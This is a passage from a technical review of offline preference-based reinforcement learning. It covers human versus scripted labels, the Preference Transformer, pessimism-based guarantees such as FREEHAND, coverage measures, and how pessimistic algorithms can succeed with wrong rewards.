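### Behaviour missing from the recordings

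The paper's strongest evidence comes from tasks in which imitation could not have succeeded. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 attempts by a random controller on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. They removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls, so every attempt lasted 200 steps and its length carried no information about the task. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps in the recordings, compared with 111 under a policy trained to balance it.

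They used the same recordings to train policies to spin the pole like a windmill. The number of steps spent spinning clockwise rose from 71 to 128, and counter-clockwise from 72 to 190. The recordings and the algorithm were the same for all three tasks, so the different behaviours must have come from the preference labels.

Results in the open maze were similar. Besides the counter-clockwise circuit, which one of the authors taught with their own labels, the method produced policies that traced a rough figure 2 or Z, or stayed near the top of the maze. In another maze, 25 queries chosen by disagreement were enough to train a policy that moved a ball to its goal by a longer route around a forbidden area.

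Six recruited participants then each labelled 100 random pairs of fragments from Maze2D-Medium, and the program used 15 of those labels. They labelled the pairs in advance because an ensemble could not retrain quickly enough between questions. The policies scored 119.8 on average when the program picked the 15 at random and 117.3 when it picked them by ensemble disagreement. Policies trained with the true reward had scored 134.6, and those trained with a constant reward about 30, so 15 human labels were enough to recover most of the gain from using the true reward.

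Shin and colleagues report that disagreement performed best in this study, but they base this on the pooled labels of all six people, where disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection scored 122.5. They suggest that a pool of 100 pairs leaves too little choice for a query rule to help, but pooling 600 pairs did not produce a clear advantage either. All six participants also succeeded in teaching the circuit of the open maze.

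### Weighing the moments in a fragment

Scripted labels are an easy test for a reward model because they depend on the same summed reward that the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes. They cannot show whether people judge fragments differently. Knox and colleagues had already found that human choices fit *regret*, a measure of how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of the best ones, better than they fit summed reward.

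Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed two other parts of the standard model. The reward for a step could depend on everything that had happened earlier in the fragment, and some steps could count for more than others. They replaced the sum of rewards with

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps in the fragment, r is the reward of a step and w its weight. A transformer, a type of network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another, computes each reward from the steps up to that point and each weight from the whole fragment. The weights add up to 1. As before, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

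Suppose a robot walks well for three steps and falls on the fourth, earning rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1. A second robot shuffles for four steps and earns 0.4 at each. The plain sums are 2 and 1.6, so the standard model gives a probability of 0.60 that a person prefers the robot that falls. If the first robot's steps are instead weighted 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, its score is −0.4. The second robot's score is 0.4 for any weights that sum to 1, so the probability that a person prefers the robot that falls drops to 0.31.

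In the trained model, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. Kim and colleagues used the weights only to explain the labels and trained the policy on the unweighted rewards. The policy therefore maximised a different quantity from the one they had fitted to people's choices.

The authors themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 random pairs of three-second fragments for each dataset. They then trained policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm used in the banana task. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On the four hopping and walking datasets, policies trained with the transformer's reward averaged 83.7, compared with 62.4 for a plain reward network and 84.4 for the true reward. On the four AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze, the transformer scored 49.4,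 the plain network 20.2 and the true reward 58.8.

Other teams using the same human labels for the hopping and walking robots found a much smaller advantage for the transformer, or none. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reports 70.2 for a plain reward network on Hopper medium-replay, where Kim and colleagues had reported 11.6, and attributes the improvement to careful tuning and training on random parts of each fragment. That network averages 87.8 over the four hopping and walking datasets, higher than the transformer. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reruns the transformer on Hopper medium-replay and gets 59.7 instead of 84.5, with large variation between runs. It omits AntMaze, where the transformer's advantage had been greatest, because of what it describes as a crucial bug in the environment.

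The benefit of a reward that depends on history is clearer when the task requires memory. With 300 labels and online training, Kim and colleagues used such a reward to train the Hopper robot to do a double backflip. Training with a reward model based only on the current state failed. That state does not include how many times the robot has already turned over, so the model cannot distinguish the second rotation from the first.

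### Labels from a hundred crowd workers

Expert labellers who know the robots may be more consistent than the people who would label in practice. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to make comparisons, typically 2,000 per task. The workers received written instructions and five examples explained by experts. The team also mixed in pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded the labels of workers who got too many of those pairs wrong. In a pilot on a driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%.

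That figure partly measures how well people followed written rules, which left little room for personal preference in two of the driving tasks. The instructions for those tasks were to prioritise reaching the endpoint, then avoiding collisions, and then to choose the faster car if the average speeds differed by more than 3 metres per second.

Yuan and colleagues compared a transformer like that of Kim and colleagues with an ensemble of three plain networks. On Hopper medium-replay, the plain ensemble scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7, the reverse of the 2023 result. On the four AntMaze datasets that both teams used, the two were almost level, at 51.7 and 51.1. The plain networks had more labels than in the earlier study and were also averaged, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. With IQL, the plain ensemble also did better on average across nine hopping,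 walking and running datasets, but the transformer did better with two other policy algorithms.

They also tested query selection with new crowd labels, using 100 for each selection rule. On Hopper medium-replay, selecting queries by disagreement scored 63.3 and selecting them at random scored 42.8, averaged over three runs. The published AntMaze result, 64.4 for disagreement and 47.0 for random queries, is doubtful. The random-query mean and standard deviation are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for CQL with the full set of labels, although this test was supposed to use IQL with 100 labels. The corresponding IQL result with the full set was 62.7, and disagreement would have almost no advantage over that figure.

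### Where human and scripted labels differ

Both teams also trained reward models on scripted labels. The averages below are for policies trained with IQL, on four datasets of hopping and walking robots in the earlier study and nine in the later one, which added a running robot:

| Study | Reward model | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Plain network | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 |
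| Kim and colleagues | Transformer | 84.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three plain networks | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |

Only the plain network in the first row did much worse with human labels, and the better-tuned network in *Inverse Preference Learning* suggests that this was largely because of how it was trained. Even when the averages were similar, scores on individual tasks could differ widely. On one large AntMaze dataset, the transformer scored 42.4 with human labels and 23.1 with scripted ones, while on another it scored 19.6 and 44.5.

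The policy algorithm can also reverse the comparison. With TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, the plain networks of Yuan and colleagues scored 74.8 with scripted labels and 51.9 with crowd labels, while their transformer scored 63.3 and 71.8. More recently, Luu and colleagues reported that their own method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven datasets. This small gap came entirely from a two-legged walking robot.

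Individual choices differ more than these averages suggest. Kim and colleagues found that their own labels often differed from scripted ones on every task. In one AntMaze pair, the script chose a robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the person chose the one still on its feet. Part of the difference came from the instructions, which told labellers to mark down a robot that fell or landed unsteadily even if it had travelled further.

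This makes the scores harder to interpret, because most of these studies grade policies by the hand-written reward. A policy that follows the labellers' wishes can score lower wherever those wishes conflict with the reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that the instructions and the rewards use nearly the same criteria, such as speed and stability for the hopping robot. That is reasonable for overall performance, but the fallen robots show that the instructions and the reward can still conflict on individual pairs.

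Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem in their driving tasks by counting how often the car reached its destination. Across three scenarios, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a hand-written, eight-component reward that the team had adjusted repeatedly. The crowd labels helped most at a left turn across an intersection, where the success rate was 70%, compared with 53% for the hand-written reward. In one recorded example, the car trained on the hand-written reward hit a vehicle in front of it, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. On a straight road, the hand-written reward did better, with 71% against 62%.

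## 2023: The first guarantees, and why the best-fitting reward is not enough

By the start of 2023, experiments on recorded data had shown that a few dozen labels can be enough to train a good policy, but nobody had proved how many labels an offline method needs or what its recordings must contain. Two papers published that year gave the first such guarantees. They also showed that the obvious procedure, maximising the best-fitting reward, can still produce a bad policy however many labels people supply.

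### From reward error to policy error

Write J for a policy's true expected return and Ĵ for its expected return under the predicted rewards. The suboptimality of the learned policy then splits into three parts:

J(target) − J(learned) = [J(target) − Ĵ(target)] + [Ĵ(learned) − J(learned)] + [Ĵ(target) − Ĵ(learned)]

The parts are how much the reward model underestimates the target policy's return, how much it overestimates the learned policy's return, and how far the learned policy's predicted return falls below the target policy's. The third part is at most the error of the planner, the algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest predicted return. If the search succeeds, this part is zero or negative.

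Suppose the target policy has a true return of 10 and a predicted return of 9, while the learned policy has a true return of 4 and a predicted return of 9.5. The suboptimality is 6. Underestimating the target policy's return contributes 1, overestimating the learned policy's return contributes 5.5, and the difference between their predicted returns contributes 9 − 9.5 = −0.5.

Overrating the learned policy is the more dangerous error. The target policy does not depend on the labels, so the reward model's errors have no particular tendency to favour it. But the planner picks the learned policy for its high predicted return, and a prediction can be high because of a large error in the policy's favour. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 0, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error for a policy picked in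 advance is typically about 1 in either direction, but the error for the policy with the highest predicted return averages 2.5 in its favour. With 1,000 policies, that average rises to 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the error worse even with the same reward model.

### Where the best-fitting reward is accurate

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) begins with a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a state, takes one action and receives one reward. Its motivating application is language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is an answer. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, and the learner estimates the weights from n preference labels by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss.

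They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

typical error in a predicted reward gap ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The typical error is the root mean square over the pairs in the dataset, C is a constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that can occur. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Maximum likelihood is therefore accurate on average over the pairs that people compared, but an error on a rarely compared pair hardly affects that average.

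### An option that won its only comparison

The danger is easiest to see when each option has its own reward and shares no features with the others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses this simplified setting to explain why optimizing a learned reward goes wrong. Suppose a robot can grip a banana in three ways, with true rewards of 0.8 for grip A, 0 for grip B and −1 for grip C. People compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 70 times. They compared C with B only once and preferred C, an outcome with probability 0.27 under the Bradley–Terry model.

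The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(70/30), or 0.85, close to the true gap of 0.8. C has no finite best-fitting reward, because a larger gap always makes its single win more probable. Its estimate therefore rises to whatever limit the designer has set. With a limit of 5, the estimated rewards are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. A policy that maximises these estimates picks C and earns 1.8 less true reward than it would with A, however many more times A is compared with B.

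Zhu and colleagues built a similar case with shared features and proved that the policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is. The case has four actions, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One comparison is between the second and third actions, and the rest are between the first two. The second action wins against the third with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood gives a feature shared by the first two actions a weight of about 1.4, the most the assumed limit on the weights allows, although the true weight is −1. The policy then picks one of those two actions and loses at least 1.

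With 500 labels, the wrong weight affects only one comparison. The weight is off by about 2.4 but adds only about 0.11 to the typical error in the theorem, so the reward estimate satisfies the accuracy guarantee even though the policy built on it fails. In a simulation of this case with 10 to 500 labels and 100 runs at each label count, the reward estimate improved with more labels but the policy did not.

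### Judging each option by its lowest plausible reward

Pessimism replaces the best-fitting reward with a set of rewards that fit the labels almost as well, and judges each policy by the lowest value it has under any of them. In the banana example, let the set contain every reward function under which the observed choices are at most e² (about 7.4) times less probable than under the best fit. Measuring each grip against B gives these values:

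| Grip | Record against B | True gap | Best-fitting gap | Lowest gap in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 wins in 100 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| B | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 win in 1 | −1 | 5 | −1.86 |

If the robot must choose one grip, it now picks A, because 100 comparisons leave little doubt that A is better than B. C could still be much worse than B despite its single win. Five straight wins would raise the lowest gap for C to 0.69, and the robot would then choose C. But if C's true gap is −1, it wins five in a row only about once in 700 attempts.

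Pessimism protects against mistaking a bad option for a good one, but it can miss a good option that people have hardly compared. If C were really the best grip, the robot would still pick A after one comparison.

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues turned this into a formula:

pessimistic value = θ̂·(φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

In this formula, θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights, φ is the policy's average features, and v is the features of a reference point. The factor f is the bound on the typical error. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared pairs differed along each feature, and λI adds a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The term after the minus sign is a penalty that is large when a policy relies on features that hardly differed within the compared pairs. With 500 labels in the four-action case, the first action's penalty is about 22 times the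 best action's.

The penalty needs a reference point because choices depend only on differences in reward. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight, because the first adds the same amount to both rewards. Without a reference, uncertainty about the first weight would make both penalties very large as λ shrinks. Subtracting one action's features from both removes the shared part. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference.

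With this change, if the true reward is in the set, which has probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest value of any policy, including whichever one the planner picks, is no higher than its true value. The learned policy therefore cannot be overrated, and the dangerous part of the decomposition disappears. The planner's part is also zero or negative, because the learned policy has the highest pessimistic value. The remaining part is the amount by which pessimism underrates the target policy, which depends only on how well the comparisons cover that policy. Zhu and colleagues bound this amount by the typical error multiplied by a coverage factor for the target policy. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on n and d by more than a constant factor.

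These results require fixed features, but training a neural network changes its features. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound has a term that does not shrink as labels accumulate, and Zhu and colleagues left open whether it can be removed. They suggest existing offline algorithms, such as conservative or implicit Q-learning, or a penalty for moving away from the original policy, as practical substitutes for pessimism. These substitutes follow the idea only loosely, because they discourage actions that are rare in the recordings, while the proof concerns rewards that the labels leave uncertain. An action can be common in the recordings even if no one has compared it with another.

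### FREEHAND

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended pessimism to comparisons of whole trajectories and to almost any class of reward functions, including neural networks. The reward can even depend on the trajectory as a whole instead of being a sum over steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first assumes that the learner knows the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after an action. It works as follows:

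1. Find the reward function in the class that makes the observed choices most probable.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin ζ of the best one. These form the confidence set.
3. For each policy, find the reward function in the set that gives it the lowest return relative to a reference policy, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In symbols, the last step is

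learned policy = argmax over π of min over r in the set of [J(π; r) − J(reference; r)]

where J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π if r is the reward. The banana example used the same rule with a margin of 2 and grip B as the reference. Zhu and colleagues define their set by a distance from the estimated weights, which requires a linear reward. A margin on the likelihood works for any reward function that can predict a choice.

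Subtracting the reference return has the same purpose as the reference point in the linear formula, because trajectory comparisons give information only about differences in return.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using the behaviour in the recordings as the reference. A policy identical to the reference has a relative return of 0 under every reward function, so the planner can always choose it. The learned policy is then at least as good as the recorded behaviour whenever the true reward is in the set. If the learner has to estimate the reference return from a sample of recordings, the guarantee is slightly weaker.

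Finding the best policy against the worst reward function in the confidence set is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose a version that alternates between gradient steps that improve the policy and steps that adjust the reward function to lower the policy's relative return, with a penalty for reward functions that fit the labels badly. They report no experiments with it. Later work on language models uses a small ensemble of reward models in place of the confidence set.

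### Two measures of coverage

The number of labels FREEHAND needs depends on how the recordings compare with the target policy. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the usual measure is state-action coverage:

C_st = max over steps, states and actions of (how often the target policy takes the action in the state at that step) / (how often the recordings do)

Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for whole trajectories:

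C_tr = max over trajectories of (probability under the target policy) / (probability in the recordings)

Both ratios are at least 1, and lower is better. A ratio is infinite if the target policy can do something that never occurs in the recordings. When people compare trajectories from two different sources, both ratios refer to one of the sources.

C_tr can be much larger than C_st. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, the actions do not affect the next state, and the target policy always moves left. The recorded behaviour moves left or right at random. At every step, the target policy moves left with probability 1 and the recorded behaviour does so with probability 1/2, so C_st is 2. But the recorded behaviour moves left at all 20 steps with probability 1/2²⁰, so C_tr is about one million. Zhan and colleagues state that C_tr can be as large as C_st raised to the power of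 the horizon, as it is here.

The guarantee itself uses a finer measure, which also depends on the class of reward functions:

C_r = max over reward functions r of (average error of r on the gap between target and reference) / (typical error of r on the gaps between recorded pairs)

If C_r is 3 and a reward function has a typical error of 0.1 on pairs from the recordings, its estimate of the target's advantage over the reference is off by at most 0.3. When the reference is the recorded behaviour, C_r is at most the square root of C_tr. It reaches that value if the class contains every possible function of a trajectory, because a function could then be wrong only on the rare recorded trajectories that matter.

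C_r is much smaller for a simpler class of reward functions. In the 20-step task, suppose the reward is a sum of 20 unknown numbers, one for each move to the left. Then C_r is √10, or about 3.2, while the square root of C_tr is 1,024. Each move varies separately across the random recordings, so the value of each can be learned even if no recording contains all 20 moves to the left.

### The guarantee and its proof

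The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(learned) ≤ √(c · C_r² · κ² · ln(M/δ) / N)

N is the number of labelled pairs, c is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and C_r is the coverage measure above. The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible return gaps, equivalent to 1/γ in the linear case. M measures the size of the reward class as the number of bands, each at most 1/N wide, needed to enclose the predicted probabilities of every reward function in the class. For a linear reward with d features, ln M grows in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

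The theorem assumes that people choose according to the preference model, that the true reward belongs to the reward class, and that returns stay between 0 and a known maximum. The target can be any policy, and the recordings need to cover only that policy. For linear rewards, the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues except for some extra logarithmic factors.

The proof first shows that the true reward is probably in the confidence set. For any other reward function, it divides the probability of the observed labels under that function by their probability under the true reward. If the true reward generates the labels, this ratio averages exactly 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so a wrong reward function rarely fits the labels much better than the true one. For this bound to cover all M bands at once, the margin ζ must be proportional to ln(M/δ).

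The next step is to show that, on pairs like the recorded ones, every reward function in the set predicts choice probabilities with a mean squared error of at most a constant times ln(M/δ)/N. Dividing an error in probability by the slope of the logistic curve turns it into an error in the return gap, which introduces κ. Pessimism then removes the learned policy from the decomposition as before, and C_r converts the error on recorded pairs into an error on the target policy.

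Zhan and colleagues also treat the case of unknown dynamics. FREEHAND then builds a second confidence set, for the probability of each next state, and evaluates every policy under the worst combination of reward and dynamics. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the horizon times the maximum return and also shrinks as 1/√N. State-action coverage is enough for this term because the recordings include what happened after every step, whereas the preference labels do not give the reward of every step.

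### The cost of the logistic curve

The factor κ can be enormous. For a gap of x in return, the inverse slope of the logistic curve is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, and the number of labels in the theorem grows with its square:

| Largest return gap | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Inverse slope κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 22,600 |
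| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so choices there carry little information about the size of the gap, as in the gamble described by Knox and colleagues. Gaps of 0 and 1 correspond to preference rates of 50% and 73%, which can be told apart with a few dozen labels.

If returns range from 0 to 5, C_r is 1, ln(M/δ) is 10 and the unspecified constant c is 1, the theorem requires about 900,000 labels to get within 0.5 of the target. In Shin and colleagues' maze experiment, however, 15 human labels were enough to recover most of the benefit of the true reward. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of labels required grows, but not for deciding how many to collect.

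Part of the excess comes from the proof, which treats every label as if it came from the flattest part of the curve. If most recorded trajectories have similar returns, people's choices between them are much more informative than in this worst case. The paper's lower bounds do not contain κ, so they do not show that the dependence on κ is unavoidable.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If each step adds between 0 and 1 to the return, the largest gap equals the horizon H, and κ grows roughly as e^H. Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth by using comparisons of two actions in the same state, where people judge each action by the return that would follow if all later actions were optimal. The relevant range is then how much worse an action can be than the best one, which can be much smaller than the range of whole returns. If the best action is always better by a clear margin, the number of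 labels needed also grows only as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed suboptimality.

This version picks the action with the highest estimate and uses no pessimism. The data must contain the states the optimal policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must be drawn from all available actions. The comparisons are also harder for people, who have to judge the long-term consequences of an action. The regret model of Knox and colleagues makes a similar assumption about how people judge.

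### Why state-action coverage seemed insufficient

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include a reward for every step, pessimistic methods need only state-action coverage. Zhan and colleagues proved that this coverage is not enough when the data are comparisons of trajectories. For any C above 1, they constructed problems with C_st at most C on which every method has an expected suboptimality of at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1. More labels do not lower this bound, even if the reward is a sum over steps.

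If trajectory coverage is at most C, the corresponding lower bound is a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/N), which does shrink as the number of labels, N, grows. For large N, this bound depends on coverage and N in nearly the same way as FREEHAND's guarantee.

Zhan and colleagues concluded that feedback on trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than feedback on steps, and that the dependence on trajectory coverage cannot be relaxed without further assumptions. This was discouraging for long tasks, where C_tr can grow exponentially with the horizon. But the impossibility proof relies on recordings that all have the same return, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 interpreted the proof differently.

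### Ratings against preferences

Comparisons reveal little when the reward gap between two options is large. Two numerical scores imply a choice and also give the size of the gap, so it might seem better to ask people for scores. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback in a contextual bandit with a finite number of states and actions.

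They assume that a person's average ratings rank the options correctly but may distort the differences between them. In their main example, an option with a true reward of r between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of r². A reward of 0.1 becomes a rating of 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in an average rating can hide a difference of 0.1 in reward. Their bounds for this example shrink as 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n, so halving the error takes 16 times as many ratings instead of four times as many.

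Noise in the ratings causes a separate problem. The standard pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from each option's average rating, with a larger penalty for options that have few ratings. Ji and colleagues proved that if the penalty is based on the variance alone, and the noise produces extreme ratings more often than a normal distribution would, the method's suboptimality can remain constant however many ratings there are. The method can still choose a bad option that has a few extremely high ratings. Basing the penalty on the full noise distribution restores convergence, but that distribution is rarely known for human raters, and the distortion still slows learning.

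For preferences, Ji and colleagues adapted the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. Its suboptimality shrinks as 1/√n, but the constant in front can be large. With 25 state-action pairs and rewards of at most 1, that constant contains an inverse slope of about 150.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the ratings are distorted while the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Ji and colleagues therefore also applied the same distortion to the rewards behind the preferences. In a problem with two options and well-behaved rating noise, the number of ratings needed is then less than σ²/4 times the number of preferences needed, where σ² measures the variance of the noise. Preferences can need fewer samples only if σ² is above 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 2, far more noise than a careful rater would produce.

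The advantage of preferences in this analysis therefore comes from assuming that they are less biased. The theorems do not test this assumption, but Ji and colleagues consider it reasonable because preference-based methods work well in practice and some experiments have found people fairly accurate when choosing among a few options.

### Rates for a particular problem

The guarantees above hold for the hardest problem of a given kind, and the hardest problem changes with the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, it has two options whose rewards are so close that the labels barely separate them. For a fixed problem, the gap between the best and second-best options does not shrink, so enough labels make a wrong choice very unlikely. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how quickly this happens with linear rewards.

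Their algorithm, RL-LOW, calculates how often each option won against each option it met and converts that share into a reward gap with the inverse of the logistic function. It caps the gap at the largest value the rewards allow. To compare two options that may never have met, it adds up gaps from other comparisons, with weights chosen to make the variance as small as possible. They proved that for large enough n,

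expected suboptimality ≤ exp(−n / (C·H))

where C depends on the largest possible reward. H measures the difficulty of the problem (it is not the horizon here) and equals the largest value of g/Δ² over all suboptimal actions. Δ is the gap in reward between an action and the best one in the same state, and g measures how indirectly the data compare the two.

If every label compares the same two options, g is 1. The difficulty is then 4 for a gap of 0.5 and 100 for a gap of 0.1, so a gap five times smaller takes 25 times as many labels. If half the labels compare A with B and the other half compare B with C, the estimated gap between A and C is the sum of two less precise estimates, and g for that pair is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5, or 4. Learning which of A and C is better then takes four times as many labels as it would if every label compared A with C.

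Chen and Tan also proved a matching lower bound for a broad group of problems. Each problem in the group can be paired with a similar one, at most eight times as difficult, so that no method can make the expected suboptimality shrink at a faster exponential rate on both, apart from a constant in the exponent.

RL-LOW uses no pessimism, but its bound is consistent with the four-action case in which the best-fitting reward fails for any n. In that case, only one of the n comparisons separates the first action from the best one, so g is n, the gap is 1 and the difficulty H is at least n. The ratio n/H therefore never exceeds 1, and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Exponential convergence requires every important comparison to keep receiving a fixed share of the labels.

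RL-LOW also needs broader data than the pessimistic methods. The compared pairs must determine the reward gap between any two actions in the same state, whereas pessimistic methods need coverage only of the target policy. Chen and Tan proved that if RL-LOW's condition fails, some other problem would produce the same labels with the same probabilities, and no method can find the best action in both problems. Pessimistic methods can't avoid this limit either, but they have a weaker guarantee that is still useful. If the labels give no information about the best action, the learned policy can still perform nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

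## 2023 to 2025: When errors in the reward harm the policy and when they do not

The 2023 guarantees bound the harm that reward errors can do, but a wrong reward does not always harm the policy. Shin and colleagues had already found that a constant reward was enough for some standard test tasks. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) went further in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training policies on rewards that favored the wrong behavior. Many of these policies still did well, sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

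### Hopping well on a reward for falling over

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard recordings with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or the true reward multiplied by −1. In the Hopper task, the true reward is mainly a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward. The negated reward penalises both, so a robot that could practise would learn to fall over at once.

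The table gives results for ATAC, an offline algorithm that evaluates a policy using a pessimistic estimate of its value. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot.

| Recordings | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
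| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper medium, the policies trained on the three wrong rewards all scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward. Imitation cannot explain this, because a policy that copied the recordings scored only 53.3. The recorded robot stayed up for 457 steps on average, while the policies trained on wrong rewards stayed up for almost the full 1,000.

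### How staying within the data replaces the reward

A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything outside the recorded data. That low value spreads backwards through the value estimates, so an action also loses value if it leads out of the data many steps later. The policy therefore learns to stay in recorded states as long as it can. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

In Hopper, each recording stops when the robot falls. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they also deleted the falling step, so the data contained only upright robots. A policy that stays within such data does not fall, and in these recordings the robots that stayed up longest also travelled furthest.

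An example shows how this can outweigh a negated reward. Suppose every upright step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −100, while falling after 20 steps is worth −18.2 if no further penalty follows, so an ordinary learner would learn to fall. Now suppose everything outside the data is worth −200, the lowest value Li and colleagues allowed ATAC's estimates to take for rewards of this size. Falling after 20 steps is then worth −18.2 − 0.818 × 200, or about −182, so hopping forever becomes the better choice.

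Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, whatever reward r it receives:

maximise J(π; r) over policies π that never leave the data

The proof covers all reward functions that agree with r on the recorded data but may be very low elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as possible under each of them. One of these functions subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the data, so a policy that often left the data would do badly under it.

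Whether the learned policy is good depends on the data. Li and colleagues call the data positively biased to degree 1/ε if, for every wrong reward under consideration, each solution to the constrained problem has a true return within ε of the best possible. Their theorem shows that the learned policy's suboptimality is then at most about ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism, provided the data also contain everything the best policy does.

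Bias of this kind can arise in several ways:

- An optimal policy produced all the recordings, so the only way to stay within them is to behave optimally. The expert dataset in the table comes close to this.
- Someone stops each attempt when it goes wrong, so longer recordings show better behaviour.
- Reaching the goal ends the task successfully, and the algorithm treats the goal as a state where the robot can remain forever. Failed attempts simply run out of time.

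Li and colleagues illustrate the last two with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while those that reached the key could stay there. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key when trained on any of the three wrong rewards, but imitation failed because it copies actions that are common in the data, even when they lead towards the point where a recording ends.

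They also tested whether pessimism alone keeps a policy within the data. They deleted every step that carried a safety cost from recordings of 16 simulated navigation and pushing tasks, then ran ATAC without an explicit safety rule. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised algorithm on each task. On the four tasks that involve circling, however, its cost was about three to six times the limit.

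### Where wrong rewards fail

The medium-replay recordings of Hopper come from many stages of a robot's training and show many ways of staying upright. Pessimism does not favour the fast ones, so the policy has to learn to prefer them from the reward. In the table, the policy trained on this data with the true reward scores 101.5, while those trained with wrong rewards score between 48.1 and 77.2.

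Falling does not end a HalfCheetah episode, and every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about quality. On the medium-expert data, which mix mediocre and excellent runs, ATAC with wrong rewards did worse than imitation. This goes against the common advice to collect recordings that are as varied as possible. Varied recordings allow a better policy if the reward is accurate, but they also create more ways for the policy to go wrong if it is inaccurate.

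The bias can also work against the user. If the recordings contain only upright robots and the user wants one to lie down, a strongly pessimistic algorithm will not learn to do so, even with a perfect reward. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct such a bias.

For every algorithm in the study except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward, using the true scores of trial runs. Someone with only a wrong reward could not have done this, so the scores show how well an algorithm can perform with a wrong reward when its settings are well chosen.

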